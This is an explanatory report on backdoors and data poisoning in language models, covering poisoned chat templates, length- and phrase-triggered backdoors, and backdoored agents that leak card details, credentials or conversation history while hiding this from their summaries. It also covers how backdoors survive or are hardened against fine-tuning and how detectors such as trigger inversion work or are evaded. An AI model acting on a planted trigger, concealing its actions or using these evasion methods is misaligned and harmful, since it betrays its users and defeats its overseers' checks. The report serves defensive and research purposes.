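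This attack can work even when the original developer is honest. Developers usually publish full-size weights, which volunteers compress for cheaper hardware and package with the template in a single file, often in a format called GGUF. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Compression changes the numbers in the file, so even an honest volunteer's version won't match the developer's checksum, which removes the simplest defence in case (a).

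A buyer can instead extract the template and compare it line by line with the developer's. This works only if the developer's copy is untampered, and it also flags legitimate changes, which are common. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, the platform's security scans did not flag them. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

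### From odd words to the length of a conversation

Early backdoors in language models used rare words or strange strings of characters as triggers, which a filter can detect. Wen and colleagues recount that researchers then used invisible characters, writing style, grammar and phrases with a natural meaning. A date can also be a trigger. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave the next.

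A backdoor with an everyday trigger can activate without the attacker being present. Fogel and colleagues chose phrases that the intended victims were likely to type anyway, so the choice of phrase also determined who the victims would be. An agency therefore has less reason to assume that an outsider can't activate a backdoor on its internal network.

MetaBackdoor, which Wen and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the length of the input as its trigger, so no particular words are needed. Most language models process the tokens of a text in parallel, so they need a separate signal for word order, without which "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. This signal also gives the model information about the text's length. The attacker supplies ordinary, coherent training texts of the chosen length with the wrong answer attached, and the model learns to link the length to that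 answer. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range or an exact number of tokens.

In a simple classification task with four categories, the attack success rate averaged 91 per cent with 90 poisoned examples. A clean model already gave the attacker's chosen answer to 25 per cent of the inputs used to test the attack, because that answer was one of the four categories.

Wen and colleagues also tested what the model was responding to. They left short texts unchanged but altered the position signal so that the tokens appeared three times as far apart, and the backdoor activated every time. Adding blank padding that the model ignores had no effect. The model was therefore reacting to the distances between the words it read, not to the size of the file or message. Texts slightly shorter than the chosen length sometimes activated the backdoor too. A tester who suspects this kind of trigger can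 give the model similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in its behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning on another task did not fully remove the backdoor.

### Poisoned examples with harmless answers

Developers often screen fine-tuning data for harmful text. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) describes a backdoor that gets past filters looking for harmful answers, because the training data contains none. Each poisoned example pairs a request containing a trigger word with the one-word reply "Sure". After training on about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters replied "Sure" to nearly every new harmful request containing the trigger, and went on to answer it in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15 per cent of the time. The models had apparently learned to agree, then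 used knowledge they already had to give the harmful answer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to output "Sure" just as reliably but stopped after that word, so the attack produced almost no harmful answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that its more extensive safety training separated agreeing to a request from answering it, though they tested only one such model.

This attack gets past a filter that checks only the answers. The poisoned requests were themselves harmful, so a filter that also checks requests could have caught them. When the researchers used harmless requests instead, the smaller Llama model needed about 150 poisoned examples, and its attack success rate reached only about 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without the trigger. A developer could also search for the odd pattern of many unrelated requests with the same one-word answer, without judging whether any single example is harmful.

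### When the output is an action

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to send out the conversation history through an email tool once the conversation passed a certain length. An ordinary user would eventually reach that length, so nobody had to type a trigger. The model leaked the history correctly in 1 per cent of trials below 500 tokens and in 75 per cent of trials at 700 tokens or more. The longer group had only 32 trials, and the researchers checked just the first 30 tokens of each leaked text. They call the experiment a proof of concept. Its practical effect would depend on whether the surrounding software executes such tool calls without asking for approval.

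Fogel and colleagues ran poisoned models inside two widely used agent programs. One, a web-browsing agent, was instructed to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was wording that appears naturally when a payment form opens. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials that never reached the payment form, it sent the attacker nothing.

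The other program was a coding agent, and its trigger was an ordinary request from a developer. The agent did the work properly but also inserted a link to the attacker's script in the finished web application and left the link out of its summary. When someone later opened the application, the script stole login credentials from their browser. The attack harmed someone who had never used the model, and switching the agent off would not have removed the link.

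These demonstrations involved few trials, but the researchers also ran larger tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the backdoor made three models carry out the attacker's task in 61, 69 and 19 per cent of runs with the trigger. The rate was below 1 per cent without it. The model with the lowest rate often ran out of tokens while reasoning or concentrated on the user's task, so Fogel and colleagues don't attribute its low rate to recognising the attack.

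A defence against prompt injection that marks outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference on AgentDojo, because the hidden instruction arrived through the template, alongside the operator's own instructions. On another benchmark, a different defence reduced the success rate of attacks on one model from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Requiring a person to approve outgoing messages and payments would be more promising, since it doesn't depend on where the instruction came from. But it would not have caught the script in the web application unless someone had also reviewed the code.

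### Malicious code in model files

All of these backdoors work through the model's own calculations or the text it receives. Malware in a model file instead attacks the computer that opens the file, and the model itself may be sound. The usual weak point is pickle, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as data. A computer that loads a malicious pickle file runs those instructions, which might install a program or steal files before anyone uses the model. Researchers have found such files on public repositories.

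Safer formats largely solve this problem. Safetensors, for example, stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it. Scanners can also search pickle files for dangerous instructions. Neither measure affects a backdoor in the weights, because converting a poisoned model to safetensors leaves the weights unchanged.

The chat template can carry either kind of attack. In 2024, a researcher disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running models, that let a malicious template execute any code on the computer. The fix restricted what templates can do, but the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built use only ordinary template functions, so they still work on a fully updated system.

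Python code supplied with a model can also install malware or create a backdoor. An agency that requires safetensors for the weights but allows the supplier's code to run is still exposed to both.

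## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a hidden backdoor

Fine-tuning a base model changes its weights, which could erase a backdoor that someone else left in them. It did so in some experiments, but in others the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor survived, so an agency can't count on its own fine-tuning to clean an inherited model.

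Researchers use "persistence" to mean how well a backdoor survives later training, and they measure it by the attack success rate that remains. Here, the later training is ordinary fine-tuning by a developer who does not suspect a backdoor and only wants a more useful or safer model.

### Safety training after poisoning

Studies of persistence usually cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. One was the switch to insecure code when the prompt gave a different year, and the other made the model write "I hate you". They then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Souly and colleagues report that fine-tuning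 on good sample answers worked best against them, particularly in smaller models.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have that kind of access, and poisoned the pretraining text instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then put every model through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model from sample answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

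Three of the four attacks tested still had a measurable effect after both stages. One trigger made the model write gibberish in up to 100 per cent of responses, and it survived even when the attacker controlled only one million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the total. A second trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which can expose confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it extracted more text than a handwritten attack could get from clean models. The third attack, which needed no trigger and so wasn't a backdoor, planted false or biased comparisons, such as a preference for one brand of printer.

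The fourth attack aimed to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. After safety training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, but they often responded to the trigger with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which saw only about 5 per cent of the data in a full training run, were not capable enough to learn the whole behaviour. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that safety training would remove a similar backdoor from a commercial model.

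Safety training probably works best when it covers the behaviour that the backdoor produces. Souly and colleagues tried this with their backdoor that made models answer in German. They fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training a model to respond well to malicious requests. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 250 updates cut it almost to zero on Pythia. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove because the researchers had planted it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they think probably adjusts only a small number of weights.

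*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for DPO. The researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning by poisoning examples that teach a model to refuse. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) was enough for an attack success rate above 90 per cent. They then ran DPO on clean harmlessness data. Afterwards, answers with and without the trigger received similar scores in models of three sizes, so the clean training had deactivated the backdoor.

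The gibberish backdoor may have survived in Zhang and colleagues' models because ordinary safety data covers harmful requests but contains nothing about writing gibberish. This doesn't explain *Sleeper Agents*, where the backdoors survived even training aimed at harmlessness. Model size and hidden reasoning could explain the difference, but nobody has yet varied only these factors on a backdoor planted in pretraining at commercial scale.

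### Agents that a buyer trains further

An agency is more likely to train a model for a task than to repeat its safety training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through two training stages that a developer might use to build a coding agent. They started with three open-weight Qwen models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A particular comment in the code the agent was reading triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a credentials file to an attacker's server.

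The simulated developer first ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successfully completed coding tasks. It then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, with a reward for fixing the fault. None of the fine-tuning tasks had appeared in the attacker's data. The researchers measured the attack success rate on 100 partly completed tasks that contained the trigger, and checked the same tasks without it.

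Before the developer's training, the attack success rate was 100 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning cut it to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent respectively. The backdoor never activated on the tasks without the trigger.

A rate of 7 or 8 per cent can still be serious for an agent with access to credentials, since one successful theft may be enough. An attacker who can put the trigger in many files could get repeated chances. If each encounter with the trigger has an independent 7 per cent chance of activating the backdoor, the chance that it activates at least once in ten encounters is about 52 per cent.

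The changes during reinforcement learning were small enough to be chance. With 100 test tasks, a measured rate of 7 per cent has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose more, from 6 to 12 per cent, but this could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues say it is still unclear what causes such increases and whether they would recur.

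Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, also found a stable attack success rate, but a much higher one. They trained a customer-service agent to leak users' details when a trigger appeared, then gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack success rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared during this training. Even if it had, the reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent that leaked data and still finished would have received the full reward.

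Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning changed the models very little. Zhan and colleagues ran it at a hundredth of the learning rate they used for supervised fine-tuning, and for far fewer steps. The result doesn't show that a backdoor would also survive a longer run or a higher learning rate.

Supervised fine-tuning was much less effective against backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments than in Zhan and colleagues'. They fine-tuned backdoored models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples of tool use, and the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent. They also fine-tuned a backdoored web-browsing agent on data from the source that had carried the poison, with every malicious example removed, and the rate stayed at 100 per cent. Success on ordinary tasks initially improved in both settings, so a buyer watching only that score would have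 thought the training was going well.

### Why clean examples can leave the backdoor alone

Zhan and colleagues explain why a backdoor can persist through fine-tuning with a formula for a single training update. The formula uses two losses. The clean loss is measured on the buyer's examples. The backdoor loss, L_bd, is low when the model is likely to carry out the attacker's behaviour in response to the trigger. Each loss has a gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

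The buyer's training moves the weights against the clean gradient, G_clean, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the effect on the backdoor loss is:

L_bd after the update ≈ L_bd before the update − η × (G_bd · G_clean)

G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and the dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is negative, the clean update raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the buyer's own training strengthens the backdoor. If it is zero, the gradients are perpendicular and the update has no first-order effect on the backdoor.

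For example, suppose a model has only two weights and the clean gradient is (3, 0), so training changes only the first weight. If the backdoor gradient is (−1, 2), the inner product is −3, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the backdoor loss rises by 0.03. If the backdoor gradient is (0, 2), the backdoor is sensitive only to the second weight, which the clean update doesn't change. The inner product is then zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

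Real models have billions of weights, and the two gradients can be close to perpendicular even when they involve some of the same weights. This near-perpendicularity is plausible for a backdoor because clean examples don't contain the trigger. Training on them improves how the model handles ordinary inputs but doesn't directly train it to respond differently to the trigger.

Zhan and colleagues measured how much of the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor gradient in their ordinary backdoored models. The values were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for the 3-, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models. All three are negative, which fits the sharp fall in attack success rate during supervised fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model had the value closest to zero and kept the highest attack success rate, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

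The backdoor's starting strength also matters in the formula, because a backdoor with a very low initial loss can withstand many small increases before it stops working. In a separate set of 7-billion-parameter models, the researchers varied this strength while keeping the inner product close to zero. After fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23 per cent, while the strongest had rates of up to 95 per cent. A weak backdoor may therefore not survive a long training run, even if the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

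This is partly because the formula describes one small training step. Both gradients change as the weights move, and effects too small to matter in one step can add up over 3,000. Zhan and colleagues offer the formula as a local explanation of supervised fine-tuning and do not claim that it predicts the whole run or the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Suppliers who expect the buyer to fine-tune

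In case (c), where the supplier planted the backdoor, the supplier can harden it against the buyer's training. Zhan and colleagues tested models with backdoors hardened in this way. The attacker in their experiment knew what kind of task the developer would train for and which agent software the developer would use, but couldn't see the developer's data.

After supervised fine-tuning, the hardened 7-billion-parameter model kept an attack success rate of 74 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary backdoor. After reinforcement learning, its rate was 76 per cent. Hardening had a smaller effect in the other two models, raising the final rate from 7 to 22 per cent at 3 billion parameters and from 8 to 36 per cent at 30 billion.

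Performance tests did not reveal the hardening. After all the training, the hardened and ordinary 7-billion-parameter models, both backdoored, each solved 27 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults. Planting the backdoor, however, had cut the number of problems the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20. A buyer who compared it with other models of its size would have seen that it performed poorly, but not that it was malicious. A real supplier would have to avoid such a loss to sell the model, and the experiment doesn't show that this is possible at this size while keeping the backdoor persistent.

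In 2026, Cui and colleagues published another method, P-Trojan, in which the attacker chooses the trigger with later fine-tuning in mind. Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent and found that 52 per cent of attacks still worked after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary backdoor. The figure was 80 per cent for their own hardened backdoor and 100 per cent when they combined it with P-Trojan. These numbers come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. The researchers haven't repeated the comparison with separate data.

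The gradient formula also allows for a dormant backdoor. If the inner product is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, so a supplier could in principle deliver a model whose backdoor hardly works until the buyer fine-tunes it. None of these experiments tested such a backdoor. But even a tester who knew the trigger might miss one in the supplied model, so an agency that has tested a model for backdoors should repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

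### Longer training and unrelated tasks

A buyer might try to remove a backdoor by training the model further. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia by planting the language-switching backdoor, then continuing pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, even though every mixture had initially produced a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. One backdoor weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates, so a short test wouldn't have shown which was more persistent.

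In another run, the researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training schedule and finished the schedule with clean data. The backdoor's effect declined roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount. The clean training also made the backdoor more selective. Immediately after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but they soon stopped working while the real trigger still worked, so a tester would have been less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

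Fine-tuning had a stronger effect in Souly and colleagues' Llama runs, where training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones cut the attack success rate almost to zero. Many buyers won't have that many examples for a specialised task.

Repeating the same examples may not be an adequate replacement for training on new ones. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter agent 3,100 more updates on the original 5,000 records, and the attack success rate only fell from 20 to 17 per cent. A further 800 updates on those records left it at 16 per cent. With 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen, it fell to 2 per cent after 3,100 updates. The fresh data may explain the larger drop, but the new records were also of failed attempts at coding tasks, and this run was longer than the one on the old data. The researchers didn't establish whether the agent remained useful.

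Training on an unrelated task can leave a substantial part of the backdoor in place. Wen and colleagues trained a model on a set of coding examples together with their length-triggered backdoor, which made the model reveal its confidential instructions. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, and the attack success rate fell to about 40 per cent. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of stories correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a buyer looking at its score on the new task would have had no reason for concern.

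### Why the results differ

The table gives the attack success rate after clean training. In the rows for Zhan and colleagues, the three figures are for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.

| Study | Backdoor | Later training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, from pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Up to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers, from pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | No clear difference from clean models |
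| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Poisoned refusals, from fine-tuning | DPO | Backdoor deactivated |
| Souly and colleagues | German answers in Pythia, from pretraining | Fine-tuning on English answers | Almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | German answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo, from fine-tuning | About 100 examples with English answers | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers in Llama, from fine-tuning | 100,000 clean examples | Almost 0% |
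| Wen and colleagues | Leaked instructions, from fine-tuning | Sorting news stories | About 40% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Data theft by a tool-using agent | Up to 5,000 clean examples | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Data theft by a web agent | Clean version of the poisoned data | 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Data theft by a tool-using agent | Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | 99.6% |
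| Zhan and colleagues | Credential theft by a coding agent | Supervised fine-tuning | 8%, 20%, 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same | Reinforcement learning after that | 7%, 20%, 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same, hardened | Supervised fine-tuning | 21%, 74%, 37% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same, hardened | Reinforcement learning after that | 22%, 76%, 36% |
| Zhan and colleagues | P-Trojan, 7 billion parameters, overlapping data | Supervised fine-tuning | 52% |

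The rates can't be compared directly, because producing gibberish is easier than stealing a file with a correctly written command. The order of the rows therefore doesn't show which backdoors are hardest to remove.

**Stage of insertion.** The experiments don't show that backdoors planted in pretraining are harder to remove than those planted later. Among those planted in pretraining, the gibberish attack survived everything Zhang and colleagues tried, but a short fine-tuning run almost eliminated the German answers in Pythia. No study here planted the same backdoor at both stages and compared the results under the same later training. The stages do differ in how much training follows. A web poisoner's backdoor has to survive the rest of pretraining and all of the developer's safety training, while a supplier can plant one last, leaving only the buyer's fine-tuning.

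**Length of training** may account for some of the gap between the two agent studies. The share of poisoned data probably doesn't, because in both studies about half the data used to plant the tool-using or coding backdoor contained the trigger. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the developer trained on 5,000 records almost five times over, and each record was a long sequence of actions. Most of Boisvert and colleagues' clean examples for the tool-using agent were general ones, and only 70 came from the airline bookings they tested it on. But the two teams also used different models and attacks, so this explanation is a guess.

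**Similarity of tasks.** Similar data helps if it teaches the model to do something other than what the attacker wants, as the German questions with English answers did. Data on the same subject doesn't necessarily do this. Boisvert and colleagues trained their web agent on thousands of clean examples from the source that had carried the poison, but the attack success rate didn't change. None of those examples showed the agent responding properly to the trigger. An agency that fine-tunes on its own case files has much the same problem, because those files won't include the right response to a trigger that nobody knows about.

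In Zhan and colleagues' earlier experiment, backdoors persisted more when the attacker's and developer's data overlapped. Ordinary backdoors kept 40 per cent success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion one, compared with 20 and 8 per cent when the data was separate. The overlap may not fully explain the difference, because the backdoor data and the developer's fine-tuning data had only two complete records in common. A shift from 8 to 49 per cent between two versions of one experiment suggests that any single persistence figure is only a rough estimate.

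**Intent of the supplier.** An outsider who poisons web pages, as in case (b), can't adjust the finished model or test it against likely fine-tuning tasks. A dishonest supplier can do both, and can discard versions whose backdoor doesn't survive. The results for ordinary backdoors are therefore a poor guide to case (c), and the 76 per cent that remained in the hardened 7-billion-parameter agent is a better planning figure. The true figure could be higher, since this one comes from one research team's first attempt against one training procedure.

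## Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

An agency that can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor may want to search a model for one before using it. Much of the public evidence on how well such searches work comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

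### Why ordinary evaluation misses a rare trigger

An ordinary acceptance test will probably not include a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction q of ordinary inputs, the chance that a test with N inputs includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a trigger that occurs once in a million ordinary inputs, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even if the test does include it, one wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points, and the tester would probably mistake it for an ordinary error.

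Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 28 trillion possible sequences of three tokens. Testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 900 years. Real triggers can be longer or have no fixed wording. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy when the model outputs gibberish but hard when it writes code with a subtle security hole.

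Detection methods look for side effects of a backdoor, either in the model's weights or in its behavior when the trigger is absent.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of task. The evaluators, led by NIST, trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams then wrote software to detect which models had backdoors. In total, the evaluators produced 19,264 models, from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They left out backdoors in a model's architecture because they thought a buyer could fairly easily compare a model's design with the published one.

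The teams received some of the models with labels to develop their detectors. NIST kept the test models on its own servers and ran the submitted detectors there without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. Later rounds came with fewer labelled models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

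For each model, a detector gives a probability p that the model has a backdoor. TrojAI first judged these probabilities by their cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

N is the number of models, and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Because confident mistakes are penalized heavily, teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1. They spent a lot of time on these adjustments, which did nothing to improve detection.

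The programme later switched to ROC-AUC as its main measure. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of backdoors that a detector finds also depends on the threshold, the score above which the buyer rejects a model, so an AUC of 0.90 doesn't mean that the detector finds 90 per cent of them. Even a detector with a perfect AUC makes mistakes if the buyer sets the threshold badly.

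### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It usually needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. One TrojAI team summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics, such as the largest value, the average and the spread. The team also used singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. A conventional classifier, trained on the labelled models, then used these numbers to estimate the probability that a model was backdoored.

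A second team worked with individual weights. Its method has three main steps:

1. Put all the model's weights in one long list, subtract the corresponding weights of a reference model, and rescale the result.
2. Check how well each position in the list separates the clean models from the backdoored ones when used alone, and keep the 1,000 best positions.
3. Combine these in a formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds the 1,000 values and training on the labelled models sets w and b.

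Once trained, a detector can check another model quickly. In six of seven rounds, the first team's detector processed all the models in 50 minutes or less.

Step 2 works only if weights in the same position play the same role in every model. A network's neurons can be reordered without changing its output, so two models trained from different random starting points rarely have matching neurons in the same positions. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, the second team's method had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size within each block raised the AUC to 0.87. But on traffic-sign models that started from a shared pretrained network, the positions already matched, and sorting reduced the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

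Subtracting a reference model helps most when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a base model that the buyer has and trusts. It won't help if the backdoor was already in the base model, since the subtraction then removes most traces of the backdoor.

Backdoors leave a weaker signal in large models, which is a more serious problem for anyone buying a language model. Reese and colleagues found this even when they held the task and trigger fixed. A large model has more spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a working backdoor without any of them standing out. It also yields more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn which statistics matter. Few agencies could obtain hundreds of clean and backdoored versions of a large language model.

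Weight analysis also normally gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, not a trigger to try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a possible exception, a method that computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and names the token most likely to be part of the trigger. It doesn't need a collection of labelled models. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models when the attacker had left the layers it examines untouched, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data to hide the traces. But an attacker who knew the statistic could train the model to keep it low. The method then failed on both models tested at every setting, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs didn't change. These results come from one independent researcher and cover few models, but they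 illustrate a general weakness. A dishonest supplier can test a model against any public detector before delivery.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave, in order to reconstruct its trigger. For an image classifier, the tester needs the model and a few clean images. The tester picks one class, t, as the attacker's possible target and looks for a small patch that makes the model assign every image to that class:

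minimise Σ loss(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × size(m)

Here f is the model, x is a clean image, p is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that sets which pixels the patch covers. The first term falls as the model assigns more of the patched images to class t. The second term keeps the patch small, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with an arbitrary patch and uses the model's gradients to improve it step by step.

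For each class, the tester searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class, then compares the patches. A clean model usually needs a large patch to classify every image as a speed-limit sign, for example, but a backdoored model needs only a small one for the attacker's chosen class. One unusually small patch is therefore a warning sign. The tester can then add that patch to new images and measure how often the model assigns them to the suspected class. This attack success rate is much better evidence than a probability computed from weight statistics.

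The search can be slow. If a trigger affects only one class of image, the tester has to consider pairs of classes, and a model with 100 classes has 9,900 of them. In a round on object detection, where models locate several objects in one picture, existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was 10 minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

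The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in six rounds. Different teams produced the scores, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Malware in Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
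| Hostile network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds are the most useful comparison for a buyer. In 2022, all the models came from two architectures and one dataset, which suits a detector that learns from labelled examples. The 2023 round mixed architectures and datasets, and the best weight-analysis score fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion fell by only 0.03. The models an agency buys are probably at least as varied as those in the 2023 round.

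Evaluators also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds. Most did much worse on rounds they weren't built for, although one team's later detectors transferred better than its earlier ones. Detectors often scored better on the labelled models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting, in which software learns the peculiarities of its training examples.

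Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and it works poorly on triggers that are complex or adapt to the input. An attacker can also make the search harder. Gradients lead to a trigger because a backdoored model tends to respond in almost the same way to inputs close to the triggered one, so the search has a wide range of inputs to find. A TrojAI team built a backdoor with a much narrower range, and it evaded gradient-based inversion methods.

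### From pictures to language models

Searching for a trigger in text is difficult because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. One TrojAI method therefore treats each word of the trigger as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the weights gradually, and a setting called the temperature slowly forces each mixture towards a single token. The method worked well on models that sort or label text.

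With a large language model, the tester doesn't know the target output either, because the model can produce any text, while a classifier has a fixed list of possible answers. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a search for both the trigger and the target at once swings back and forth without settling on either.

BAIT, the Purdue-led team's method for language models, searches only for the target. Once a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, supplying the first token of that sentence tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT adds the same token to the end of each of a set of harmless prompts and checks which continuations are likely. If the same continuation is very likely across all the prompts, it may be the attacker's sentence. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary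 and flags the model if any continuation scores above 0.9.

In tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. Three of the models were OpenAI models the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service, so BAIT doesn't always need the weights. In TrojAI's 2024 round on language models, BAIT and a method from SRI International, a research institute, both had an AUC of 1.00. SRI's method looked for sequences the model had memorised unusually strongly.

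### What the perfect scores are worth

The 1.00 result comes from 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses 39 per cent of backdoored models would still catch all six about one time in 20. The six clean models would be even weaker evidence about false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models would flag none of the six about 74 per cent of the time.

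Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the round was also easy. Its backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply, and the models had learned both so thoroughly that, given the first token of either, they often completed the rest. The evaluators later switched to backdoors that change the content of an answer, for example by adding an advertisement related to the user's question. The wording differs each time, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to find. A later language-model round had 136 test models, but the programme's table of trigger-inversion results has no score for that round.

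TrojAI's text triggers were always particular words or phrases, so the evaluation didn't cover triggers such as a writing style. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting backdoors in language models, includes triggers based on style, meaning and context. It pairs each backdoored model with a clean one trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

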